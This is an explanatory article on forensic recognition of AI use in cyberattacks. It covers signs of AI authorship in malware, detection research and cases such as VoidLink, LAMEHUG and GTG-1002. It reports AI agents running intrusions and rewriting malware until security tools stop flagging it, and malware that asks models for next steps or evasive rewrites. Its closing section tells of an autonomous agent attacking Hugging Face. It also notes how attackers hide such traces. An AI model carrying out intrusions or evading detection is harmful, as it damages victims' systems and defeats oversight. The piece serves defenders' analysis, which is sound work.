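# Whether AI-written malware and AI-assisted intrusions can be recognised in forensic evidence

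## What AI may have done in an attack, and where a trace could remain

Forensic recognition of AI use means trying to establish, from what an attacker left behind, whether a language model had a part in a cyberattack and what it did. A language model is an AI system that generates text and program code, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Security firms and AI companies now publish such findings every few months, but they use "AI" for several different things, each of which leaves traces in a different place.

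Malware is software made to do harm, for instance by stealing passwords or locking files for ransom. An intrusion is a break-in to a computer or network, with or without malware; a stolen password is often enough. A script is a program stored as readable text, including its comments and names. A compiled program has been translated from such text into machine instructions, which removes the comments and usually most of the names. Much malware receives instructions from a command server, a computer under the attacker's control. Forensic evidence is whatever an attack leaves for later examination, such as files, log entries and records of network traffic. Threat-intelligence firms collect this evidence, study the attackers and sell or publish what they learn. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm of this kind, based its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations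 in a single year.

### Four claims that reports often merge

In announcing its yearly report on attackers, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) put those who used AI to generate commands under the same heading as those who broke into other people's AI systems. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, used a broader collection for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It includes ransomware driven by a language model, and also cryptocurrency miners whose only connection to AI is "ChatGPT" in the file name. Excluding cases where AI was only the bait or the target leaves four claims about what AI may have done in an attack.

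One claim is that the malware is AI-written code, meaning that a language model wrote all or most of it, whether or not the finished program contains any AI. HP's researchers made this claim in 2024 about a set of scripts, and Check Point's researchers made it in 2026 about VoidLink, a large attack framework. FunkSec, a family of ransomware, is a borderline case, because several research teams judged that a language model had helped to write part of it. FunkSec switches off Windows Defender, deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps and replaces the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note, all without running any AI on the victim's computer.

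AI-calling malware, by contrast, sends requests to a language model while it runs. The standard example is LAMEHUG, also known as PROMPTSTEAL, which arrived as an email attachment posing as an image generator. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* explains that the program did generate images from prompts, while a separate thread in the background queried a language model. The malware reached the model through the hosting platform Hugging Face, and the model supplied short Windows commands for collecting and stealing information, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*. Google saw APT28, a group with links to Russian military intelligence, use the malware in Ukraine. A person could have written every line of the program around those requests, so an investigator can't tell who wrote malware from the fact that it calls an AI.

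An AI-assisted intrusion is one in which the attacker used AI for some of the work. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker got in by ordinary means, through login pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second check. The attacker had commercial AI services write scripts and step-by-step attack plans. Once, the attacker gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into the machines they still couldn't reach.

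In an AI-run intrusion, an AI agent carries out many of the steps against the target. The best-known case, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-1002, was first noticed by the company in mid-September 2025 and reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), later described how the attack worked. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on their own machine and connected it to open-source tools for testing network security. The agent scanned the targets, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, choosing what to probe next without waiting for an operator. People set the direction and ordered the final download of data.

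Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, a survey by another threat-intelligence firm, calls the GTG-1002 case highly contested, because by Anthropic's own account people still made about a tenth of the interventions. This counts against calling the attack "autonomous", but much less against saying that an AI agent executed the commands, which is all that "AI-run" requires. GTG-1002 is also no longer the only such case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), from the end of October, covers recent intrusions in which attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets a model plan and operate tools over many steps. CyberInsider reported another case from Google's research, in which a criminal used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

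Several of the four claims can be true of the same attack, but none implies another. The GTG-1002 intrusion was AI-run but relied on existing tools, not on AI-written malware. The FortiGate attacker combined AI assistance with AI-written scripts. The difference between "assisted" and "run" is one of degree, and the most usable test is whether a person or the model issued the commands against the target. A person who pastes a model's suggestions into a terminal is being assisted, while a model that opens the connection and types the commands is running that part of the attack.

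### The four places where evidence may lie

Attackers mostly use AI before they have any contact with a victim. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network. The sample includes only one company's users, and only those whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. They are consistent with an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. *Detection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that much of this activity takes place where the target organisation cannot see it. A later entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), makes the same point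 about research on targets. The Iranian group APT42 used language models to look for official email addresses, and the North Korean group Kimsuky used them to identify think tanks and experts to deceive, so the targets had nothing to examine until an email arrived.

The victim's machines hold the malware itself, any scripts the intruder left and a partial history of commands. They are the best place to find AI-calling malware, because such a program has to contain the instructions it sends to the model and, usually, a key to an account with the AI service. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how researchers at the security company searched a large public malware repository for both and found previously unknown malware. AI-written code is harder to recognise. Its only traces on the machine are signs of AI authorship in the code, which are features more common in AI-written code than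 in human-written code, and compilation destroys many of them.

Network logs record which computers communicated and when. Recorded Future found no malware in real use that carried its own model, so the known AI-calling programs had to query an outside model, and the log may show a request to an AI service. But employees also make such requests. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports an average of 69 prompts per employee per month, across ten AI tools per organisation. Malware can also contact an AI service for reasons other than querying a model. The internet company Akamai describes a backdoor called SesameOp, whose makers sent it orders through OpenAI's interface instead of a command server, and a newer piece of malware that hides its traffic among requests to language models.

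In GTG-1002, an AI-run intrusion, the agent ran on the attackers' machine, so its conversation with the model passed between that machine and Anthropic. The victim of such an attack can see only the commands that arrived and their timing. A burst of activity faster than anyone can type may suggest an AI agent, but ordinary automation can produce that too.

The attacker's servers may hold development files, such as plans, prompts, source code and files that AI tools generate as they work. These can answer questions that evidence from the victim's machines leaves unresolved, but investigators seldom see them. Amazon's investigators did in the FortiGate case because the attacker had left AI-generated attack plans, stolen configurations and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

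Provider records are the logs an AI company keeps of how its models were used. They can contain the request, the answer and, with an agent, the commands it issued, which is why Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 step by step. But each company has records only for its own models. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial providers, and neither would have had a complete record. Attackers who run an open model on their own hardware leave no provider records at all, although Check Point Research found that few do this productively. The account in the records may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

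| Place | Who normally has access | AI-written code | AI-calling malware | AI-assisted intrusion | AI-run intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's machines | The victim and the investigators it hires | Suggestive, mainly in scripts | Strong: prompts and keys in the file | Weak | Suggestive: pattern of commands |
| Network logs | The victim and its network provider | None | Good, if the request came from the malware | Usually none | Suggestive: speed and timing |
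| Attacker's servers | The attacker; others after a mistake or a seizure | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Provider records | The AI company, and those it chooses or is obliged to inform | Strong, for its own models | Strong, for its own models | Strong, for its own models | Strong, for its own models |

As the access column shows, a victim's own investigators start with only the evidence in the top two rows. That evidence is good for identifying malware that calls an AI model, but poor for identifying nearly all other uses of AI in an attack.

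### Recognition, detection, model identification and attribution

Recognising that AI was used is different from detecting that a program is malicious. Unit 42 wrote that the AI component of malware "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." Security software on a computer largely monitors behaviour, and a program that disables the antivirus and deletes the backups is behaving like ransomware, whoever or whatever wrote it. Palo Alto's product raised an alert for every variant of FunkSec that ran on a customer's machine, without having to determine how the code was written. Even a perfect detection record is therefore no evidence that anyone noticed the AI.

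Unit 42's remark applies well to AI-written code but poorly to malware that calls an AI model, since a program that requests its next command from a model does execute differently. SentinelOne's researchers also point out that signatures, the stored fragments scanners use to recognise a file, fail against code generated only at run time. The remark is also a vendor's comment on its own products, and the customer data behind it end in June 2025. Anthropic has since described GTG-20006, an espionage operation whose tradecraft and targets point to the Russian state, in which AI agents checked whether security products had flagged the group's malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it was no longer flagged. AI did help with evasion in that case, but the file that reached the victim was still an ordinary program, with no record of how many times an agent had revised it.

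An analyst can recognise that an attacker used AI without identifying the model. AWS was confident that the FortiGate attacker used AI and could distinguish the roles of two services, one as the main tool-builder and planner, the other as a second opinion inside a particular network. It did not publish their names. The model may be easy to identify in malware that calls an AI model, because the program has to specify where to send its requests. An analyst who has only a recovered script has to rely on its style.

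Attribution, or naming the attacker, is a separate task, and evidence of AI use can make it harder. AWS had the attacker's own notes but could not name the attacker. Its profile described a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, with low to medium skill. Investigators used to treat the quality of an operation as a clue to who was behind it, because they assumed that only a well-funded team could produce good tools in quantity. Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable because it has seen lone operators sustain campaigns that would recently have required many skilled people. An investigator who misses the use of AI in such a case may wrongly look for a team.

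### How much AI did, and whether it mattered

By 2026, investigators could learn little from the mere fact that an attacker had used AI. Software developers had taken up AI coding tools in large numbers during 2025, and criminals adopted the same products, as Check Point Research observed. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, and the interface an attacker chose was unrelated to how dangerous the attacker was. Proof that a script came from a coding assistant therefore often shows only that its author uses the same tools as other programmers.

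It is more useful to ask how much of the attack AI carried out, and Recorded Future offers a five-level scale for this. The first level covers prototypes and demonstrations. The second covers attackers who use AI for familiar tasks such as writing phishing emails and code, the third malware that consults a model during the attack, the fourth AI-led operations with a person still involved, and the fifth campaigns with no human oversight. Recorded Future's survey, which runs to late 2025, placed nearly every case on the first three levels, only GTG-1002 on the fourth and none on the fifth. Cases from 2026 have also reached the fourth level. The scale mixes how central AI is to an attack with how seriously anyone has used the technique, so PromptLock, ransomware built around a language model, is on the lowest level because it turned out to be an academic experiment.

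It is harder to establish whether AI made a difference to an attack than how much of the work it did. Anthropic calls this difference uplift, meaning how much more harm the attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Measuring it requires a comparison with an attack that never took place, so there is no evidence of that attack to recover. Counting the attacker's techniques does not help much. GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, against 16 for the median account, but several of the accounts that Guru and colleagues rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because an agent chained the techniques together. An investigator can learn this from the AI provider's records, but would struggle to infer it from a list of what happened on the victim's machines.

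In the FortiGate case, AWS attributes the campaign's scale to AI, because the number and variety of custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. In its view, AI added little technical depth. The attacker could not compile custom exploits or debug failed ones, and moved on to easier networks when one was well defended. AWS could judge this because the attacker's notes recorded failures as well as successes. The break-ins needed only exposed login pages and weak passwords, a method that works without AI, so the case for uplift depends on how many devices one person could compromise in five weeks.

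## Judging recovered code: the signs analysts cite and how much they prove

AWS could read the FortiGate attacker's own notes, but most investigators have only a file from the victim's machine and have to judge from the code whether a language model wrote it. The analyst first determines whether the file is a script or a compiled program, then lists the signs of AI authorship, considers what else could have produced them, and estimates the probability that a model wrote the code. Security firms tend to publish the list of signs and a conclusion but explain little of the reasoning that connects them.

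### What survives compilation

Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, vice-president of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. In malicious scripts that look AI-written, Kaye finds comments describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. Ordinary software developers consider it good practice to comment each function, but malware authors rarely do it.

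Analysts read a compiled program with a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code from the machine instructions but cannot recover the comments. Messages that the program displays or logs can survive, because the program needs them when it runs. Kaye looks for messages that all follow one pattern, with the spelling and grammar of a professional product. The messages can also contain emojis.

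That leaves little evidence, and many attackers also obfuscate their programs, deliberately scrambling the code to slow analysis. Kaye finds it hard to tell whether an author devised an unusual scrambling technique alone or with AI. As far as she knows, she has not taken apart any fully AI-written malware in her current job, and she uses VoidLink as her benchmark for such malware. Her list therefore describes code she suspects was written with AI, apparently without confirmed cases to check it against.

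Kaye also notes that malware authors have long copied example code from the internet, often leaving in placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass". A language model can supply the same example, so a placeholder suggests that the attacker did not write that passage but does not show whether it came from a web page or a chatbot.

### The French invoice of June 2024

HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (September 2024) describes an early case of suspected AI-written malware. In June 2024, HP's security software isolated a French-language email attachment that posed as an invoice. The attachment was a web page that asked for a password, and its JavaScript contained an encrypted file. Hiding a file this way, known as HTML smuggling, is a means of getting malware past mail filters. The attacker had implemented the encryption correctly, so only the right password would open the file. HP did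 not have the text of the email, but its researchers worked out that the hidden file must be a ZIP archive, assumed a simple password, and tried candidates until one worked.

The script inside was written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. It stored several pieces of data in the Registry, the Windows settings database, and saved a JavaScript file that a scheduled task then ran. The JavaScript took a PowerShell script out of the Registry and injected it into a new process. That script started two more programs, which loaded AsyncRAT into a legitimate process. AsyncRAT is a free, open-source tool for controlling someone else's computer, so the attacker only had to develop the chain that delivered it.

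The researchers were surprised that the attacker had not obfuscated the VBScript or the JavaScript. Comments throughout explained what each line did, even in simple functions. HP Wolf Security thought it "highly likely" that the attacker had used generative AI to develop the scripts, because of their structure, their consistent comments and the names chosen for functions and variables. In its press release, HP (2024) added that the names were in the author's native language, and called the signs "strong indications" of AI use. HP's finding covered only the two scripts, not AsyncRAT, the program that did the spying.

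HP's researchers also had their own AI write a script, according to SecurityWeek's *AI-Generated Malware Found in the Wild*, and the result had a very similar structure and similar comments to the recovered one. The test showed that a model can produce such a script, but it did not measure how often people write similar ones. Programming tutorials also explain code line by line for beginners, and a French-speaking novice who had pasted a script together from tutorials might have left much the same file. HP's report does not discuss that possibility.

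Patrick Schläpfer, HP's principal threat researcher, argued that attackers normally hide their intentions, so fully commented code pointed to an AI assistant. But the comments are better evidence of inexperience than of AI. His colleague Alex Holland rated the attack as low-grade: it used a free payload, a delivery trick that needs no programming skill and a single command server. That description fits a beginner using either a chatbot or a tutorial. "Highly likely" was a strong phrase for AI involvement, but a chatbot was probably the better guess, because the scripts formed a working chain in a consistent style, which is harder to get by pasting code together.

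SecurityWeek noted that without the comments, it would have been almost impossible to tell whether AI had written the script. It said more experienced attackers were probably also using AI without leaving such clues, and called that use "largely undetectable and unprovable."

### Three judgements from 2026

Two years later, Google made a more ambitious claim with better evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a Python script that criminals planned to use in a mass attack. The script exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. It let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check. Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, though it did not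 believe the model was its own Gemini.

Some of Google's signs resemble HP's. The script had many docstrings (the explanatory notes that Python programmers attach to functions), detailed help menus and textbook formatting. It also contained an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of security flaws. An undisclosed flaw has no published score to copy. A person could work one out with the public formula, but a criminal has little reason to put a severity rating in a private attack tool. A model trained on published security advisories, which normally include a score, may well add one unasked.

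Google is confident that the criminals used a model both to find the flaw and to write the script, but the evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker. The flaw was a logic error, an unjustified exception that a developer had written into the login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that language models are good at spotting such errors, while conventional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input. But human reviewers find logic errors too, so a criminal could have found this one unaided and used a model only to write the script. The wording of Google's claim is also in some doubt. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* quotes Google as having high confidence that the criminals "likely leveraged" a model, while Google's page does not include "likely".

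The same Google report describes CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, whose comments point out which blocks of code are never used. Google thinks the attacker asked a model for filler to disguise the malicious part, and that the model labelled the filler as it wrote it. A person adding decoy code by hand would be unlikely to mark it as a decoy, so these comments are much better evidence of AI use than tidy commenting is.

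The firm Huntress went furthest in its wording. In an intrusion on 3 June 2026, an attacker logged in to a company's Windows server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a script called Untitled1.ps1 to map the network. Windows had logged the script's text as it ran, so the investigators could rebuild it in full. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* calls it "undeniably AI-generated" on four grounds:

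- Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that someone had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code worked.
- It contained an example server name that the attacker had never replaced. According to UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency response team, the name was "Server1.HR.local".
- It tried five methods in turn to find the domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts, where a human author would typically choose one or two.
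- It printed its progress in four colours.

The script also produced a formatted web page summarising the data it had collected, which Huntress thinks the model added on its own initiative.

Each of these signs has another possible explanation. People who share scripts on forums also say that they work and have been fixed. Copied code brings placeholders with it, as Kaye's example shows, and "Server1.HR.local" could also be left over from a test network or an earlier victim. A person could have chosen the colours, which the Huntress analyst admits to liking too. The combination is still hard to explain without a model, because a single author who took the care to write five fallbacks and a polished report would probably have replaced the example name. AI authorship is very probable here, but the evidence isn't strong enough to justify "undeniably".

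CrowdStrike's judgements are the hardest to assess because its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) does not explain how its analysts reached them. The report describes tools used by state-linked attackers as "LLM-generated", and mentions their "professional commenting" and their ability to reconnect after a lost connection. The next sentence describes criminals' scripts and password-stealing tools as "likely written by LLMs". The report does not explain why only the second judgement includes "likely".

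CrowdStrike's earlier *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) is more specific. It reports that two kinds of ransomware, RALord and FunkLocker (the FunkSec ransomware), share encryption flaws specific to templates generated by WormGPT, a model without safety restrictions. Such flaws can survive compilation because they are part of what the program does. They are evidence that WormGPT was used only if they are peculiar to it. If they also occur in a public code sample, both developers could have copied that sample. CrowdStrike does not describe the flaws in enough detail for an outsider to check.

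### Which signs carry the most weight

A sign typical of AI is strong evidence only if a person would rarely have left it. ReliaQuest's *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks*, from another security vendor, ranks signs in much this way. It counts a reference to a software library that does not exist among the stronger single indicators, because models sometimes invent plausible names. It also ranks leftovers from the chat window, such as stray formatting marks or "Certainly! Here is the script you requested", above matters of style. The table applies the same reasoning to the signs in the cases above.

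| Sign | How else it could arise | Survives compilation? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted chatbot reply | Hardly any other way | Only inside a displayed message | Strong |
| Invented library or severity score | A private library; a score worked out by hand | Sometimes | Strong |
| Comments that label decoy code as decoy | A careless human author | No | Strong |
| Flaw peculiar to one model's output | Two authors copied the same sample | Often | Strong, if the flaw really is peculiar |
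| Placeholder left in | Tutorial or open-source code | Sometimes | Moderate |
| Many redundant fallbacks | Code merged from several sources | Partly | Moderate |
| Comment on every line | Tutorial; tidy programmer | No | Weak to moderate |
| Emojis, colours, help menus | Taste; open-source code | Often | Weak |

Even a strong sign, such as a pasted chatbot reply, proves only that the text went through a chatbot at some point. The attacker may have written the program and asked the chatbot just for comments or a translation, so an analyst needs signs throughout the file to call the whole program AI-written.

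ReliaQuest also warns that one indicator rarely proves AI use, and that signs that are easy to remove will become less common as attackers learn about them. It expects patterns across a campaign to last longer, such as dozens of near-identical files reaching different victims within a short period. Ordinary automation can also produce these patterns, so they would need supporting evidence from the code.

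### What automated detectors achieve

Software might weigh such signs more consistently than an analyst can. Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on code of known origin and test it on code it has not seen. The most impressive results are in identifying which model wrote a piece of code, a different task from determining whether a model wrote it.

Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, had eight models write 32,000 C programs. Their classifier picked the right model out of five 95.4% of the time, and could tell GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o 97.6% of the time. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, gave 20 models the same 250 web-server tasks ten times each, which produced 50,000 programs. Accuracy in identifying the right model was 95.8% with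 five candidates and 88.5% with all 20. It was still 91% after a tool had minified the code by removing comments, spacing and formatting, and 93% after a tool had shortened the names in the code.

The JavaScript results are the best evidence that a model's style appears in its code as well as its comments. Tihanyi and colleagues found the clearest differences between models in how data moves through a program, which an analyst reading by eye would probably miss. But both datasets consist entirely of AI-written programs, so a classifier trained on them assigns every script to one of the models it was trained to recognise, even if a person wrote it.

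*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether classifiers can tell human-written code from AI-written code, using two million samples from people and 77 models in nine programming languages. In the main test, the classifiers learned from Python, Java and C++, then had to judge code in other languages and from other kinds of software. Performance was "far below practical usability", particularly on unfamiliar material, code a person and a model had produced together, and code a model had written to look human. The team used standard classifiers and did not aim for the best possible score, so a purpose-built detector might do better.

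Earlier studies had reported much higher figures under easier conditions. Tihanyi and colleagues cite one that separated human from AI-written C code with 92% accuracy, but GPT-4 was the only model it included. Bisztray and colleagues cite a benchmark called CodeMirage, on which detectors scored 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. The score fell to 0.65 when a second model reworded the code. Orel and colleagues cite the same benchmark but put its best detectors above 0.80 on reworded code.

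None of the three papers tested its classifiers on malware or on compiled programs. Bisztray and colleagues cite older research that identified human programmers from compiled code less accurately than from source code but well above chance, so a detector for compiled AI-written code may be possible. The data also lack scripts from real attacks. The nine languages in *AICD Bench* include neither VBScript nor PowerShell, and its team filtered out non-English material, which would have excluded HP's French scripts whatever programming language they used. The models in all three datasets date from 2025 or earlier, and Tihanyi and colleagues warn that models' fingerprints can change rapidly as new ones appear. *AICD Bench* does test classifiers on models missing from the training data, but only on identifying a model's family.

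### Putting a probability on it

To estimate the probability that a script with a given sign is AI-written, an analyst needs to know how common AI-written scripts are, how often they show the sign, and how often other scripts show it. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 30% of the malicious scripts an analyst receives are AI-written, and that a sign appears in 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 scripts, 180 of the 300 AI-written ones show the sign, as do 35 of the 700 others. Finding the sign therefore raises the probability that a script is AI-written from 30% to 84% (180 of 215), while its absence lowers the probability only to 15% (120 of 785).

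If tidy programmers and copied tutorials are more common than the analyst thought, and the sign appears in 20% of human scripts, then 140 human scripts show it alongside the same 180 AI-written ones. A script with the sign has only a 56% chance of being AI-written. The whole difference comes from the higher false positive rate. HP's test with its own AI could not measure that rate, and Google, Huntress and CrowdStrike did not publish one for their signs.

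The share of all scripts that are AI-written matters as much. If the sign still appears in 60% of AI-written scripts and 5% of human-written ones, but only 5% of all scripts are AI-written, a script with the sign has a 39% chance of being AI-written. HP made its judgement in 2024, when by its own account there was little evidence of attackers using AI to write malicious code. The same comments in a script from 2026 would justify more confidence that AI wrote it, because many more programmers, including criminals, now use coding assistants.

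Several signs together can justify more confidence than one, but only if they are independent. In the first version of the example, a second, equally good and independent sign would raise the probability from 84% to 98%. Neat comments, help menus and textbook formatting are not independent, because a person with tidy habits tends to produce all three. An analyst who counts them as three separate signs will be overconfident. An invented severity score has little to do with tidiness, so in Google's case it is meaningful additional evidence.

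The absence of signs calls for more caution than their presence, because editing or compilation may have removed them. A compiled program contains no comments, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so their absence leaves the probability of AI authorship unchanged at 30%.

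## Evidence from outside the code: leaked files, live AI requests and provider records

Analysts seldom learn whether their judgement of a piece of code was right. VoidLink, a framework for taking over Linux servers, especially cloud servers, is an exception. One firm published an estimate based on the program alone, and four days later another published the developer's own files. VoidLink's core is an implant, which runs on the victim's machine and receives commands. It also has more than 30 add-on modules and several rootkits, which hide the intruder's files, processes and connections by altering what the operating system reports.

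### VoidLink, from the program to the developer's files

Check Point Research published its first analysis of the VoidLink malware on 13 January 2026. In its follow-up article, *VoidLink* (2026), it wrote that the malware's maturity and flexible design at first suggested "a larger development effort by an advanced actor."

Three days after the first analysis, Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. The cloud-security company had found debug messages in exactly the same format in every module, and the stock name "John Doe" in a decoy reply. Components all carried the label "v3", and the program's structured replies filled in every possible field. Such features can survive compilation, but Sysdig also had more evidence than usual because one variant carried about 700 kilobytes of its own source code, including comments, so that it could compile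 a rootkit on the victim's machine.

On 20 January, Check Point Research published the development files, which the developer had left in an open directory on a server. The files showed that the developer had used TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding assistant. TRAE automatically saves helper files containing parts of the user's instructions, and the developer had apparently copied these to the server along with the source code. The earliest planning document, dated 27 November 2025, set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, each with its own programming language. The researchers doubted that the plan was evidence of a well-funded organisation, because they had watched the malware grow much faster than the schedule allowed. A test report dated 4 December recorded more than 88,000 lines of code. The researchers concluded that a model had written the plan and nearly all the code, probably under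 one person's direction.

The helper files are the best evidence of AI authorship, because TRAE produces them when someone uses its assistant. Check Point Research also gave the leaked specifications to a model, which produced code resembling VoidLink's. That is weaker evidence, because the specifications were so detailed that human programmers following them might have written similar code.

The claim that one person built VoidLink in under a week is less certain. A compiled copy had reached VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, by about 4 December, which independently supports the end date. The start date depends on the earliest surviving document. The developer also gave the model some existing code to start from. Check Point Research thinks the model rewrote all of it, but the company did not have the full conversation.

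Rhys Downing, a researcher at the security company Ontinue, examined the compiled implant after the leak had become public. In *VoidLink*, he describes start-up steps labelled as phases up to 8, with no Phase 7 and two different functions called Phase 5. He thinks the numbering went wrong because a model wrote the steps in response to separate prompts. He also found long rows of equals signs and status messages with formal wording such as "successfully". But a person could leave the same gap and duplicate in the numbering by deleting one step and inserting another. Because the AI's role was already known, his findings can't show whether an analyst would have recognised it without the leak.

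### Did the code contain traces?

In a summary of its research from January and February, Check Point concluded from VoidLink that AI involvement "leaves no traces in the code itself". Sysdig's list contradicts this, since the company's researchers had found several traces and judged AI assistance likely before the files came out. Check Point also says that analysts learned how VoidLink was developed only because of the developer's mistake. That claim is better supported, because nobody could have worked out from the program that the developer used TRAE or that a model had invented three teams. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from July, says more defensibly that AI's involvement is "often invisible in the finished artifact".

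Sysdig's success is only one case, which isn't enough to check whether an analyst's 75% estimates are right about three times in four. The claim of "AI assistance" was also broad enough to be correct whether a model had written a tenth of the code or all of it.

Sysdig was more specific about the division of labour, and here the later evidence counts against it. It thought a skilled Chinese-speaking developer had supplied the expertise and the architecture, and had used AI for routine parts such as logging and templates. It gave four reasons:

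- The comments were in precise, natural Chinese.
- The code showed deep knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.
- Features such as resumable downloads and multiple fallbacks suggested experience of real attacks.
- The developer had chosen Zig, an unusual programming language for malware.

The leak undermines the first reason, because the developer instructed the model in Chinese and the model's planning documents were in Chinese too. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* provides evidence against the second. Its researchers found a separate data dump containing the source code of VoidLink's rootkits, along with compiled versions and scripts. They attributed it to the same developer because of its Chinese comments and its use of Alibaba Cloud servers. One server address in the dump matches the one Sysdig decoded from VoidLink's loader.

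Elastic Security Labs thinks a model wrote the comments. A three-line decryption loop has a comment explaining that it performs decryption, which an experienced kernel programmer would hardly bother to write. Sysdig had been impressed that the code worked around a change in Linux 5.7, but Elastic Security Labs says the workaround is now standard in rootkits. A model could have learned it from public code.

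The dump also shows that some of the apparent expertise came from trial and error by the developer, the model or both. Sysdig had quoted a comment that called one way of hiding network connections "more stable". Elastic Security Labs found ten successive attempts at this part of the rootkit, some with notes on approaches that had failed.

Sysdig's third reason is ambiguous. Sysdig counted multiple fallbacks as a sign of human experience, whereas Huntress counted them as a sign of AI in the script it examined. The developer could have chosen Zig, but so could the model, which wrote the plan that assigned Zig to one of the teams.

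There is better evidence of what the person did. Elastic Security Labs points to real server addresses in the usage examples, rootkits compiled for particular versions of Linux, and a start-up script designed to hide another implant already running in memory. It concludes that a person set the requirements and tested the results on real systems while a model wrote and corrected the code. It thinks someone who understands the concepts but can't write kernel code could now produce such a rootkit. Check Point Research concludes nearly the opposite, that AI is most dangerous when a capable developer is in charge. Downing infers from the leftover messages that hardly anyone reviewed the code.

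The evidence fits a person who knew what a good attack framework needs and could tell when it worked, but it does not show whether that person could have written the kernel code unaided. Even the repeated testing is not conclusive, because coding agents can also compile and test programs.

### Malware that calls a model

Analysts need much less inference to recognise malware that calls an AI model, such as LAMEHUG, because the prompts are in the file. PROMPTFLUX, a script that Google's analysts described in November 2025, sends Google's Gemini model a prompt to rewrite the script's code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. An analyst can identify such malware from the prompt, the address it is sent to and the code that uses the reply, without judging programming style.

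Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, describes CAIRN, a tool that searches for such malware. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, built it to work from file metadata, without downloading or running the malware. CAIRN sorts samples into three tiers. Files in the lowest tier only contain AI-related text. Files in the middle tier contain several such traces, which together suggest that the program uses a model. The top tier is for confirmed, named malware families.

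The lowest tier proves little, because some malware contains text meant to mislead a defender's AI scanner, and it can do this without calling a model itself.

CAIRN's first published find, CLOSEDQUORUM, is a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It prompts four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose its next step from a fixed menu, which includes stealing data and injecting code into other programs. It follows the option with the most votes, and DeepSeek's choice breaks ties. The attacker doesn't need a command server, which defenders could otherwise find and block.

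A file like this proves that its author designed it to consult a model, but not that the request succeeded on a particular victim's machine, where the network may have blocked it or the provider may have cancelled the key. To show that it succeeded, an investigator needs network logs, traces of the resulting actions or the provider's records. The model's replies may also be missing, and a later test cannot reliably reconstruct what LAMEHUG ran on a victim's computer because the same prompt could produce different commands.

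An attacker can also hide the evidence by encrypting the prompts, or by having the malware contact an ordinary-looking server that forwards its requests to a model. A search of file metadata would then probably find nothing.

### What the victim of an AI agent can see

The victim of an AI-run intrusion has to infer from the intruder's actions that it is an AI agent. Hugging Face, the platform through which LAMEHUG reached its model, did this correctly when it was attacked in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an "autonomous agent framework". The company had seen many thousands of actions spread across a large number of short-lived computing environments, but it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. According to Scientific American, OpenAI said it had discovered this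 "after investigating", and that the models behind the agent included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one.

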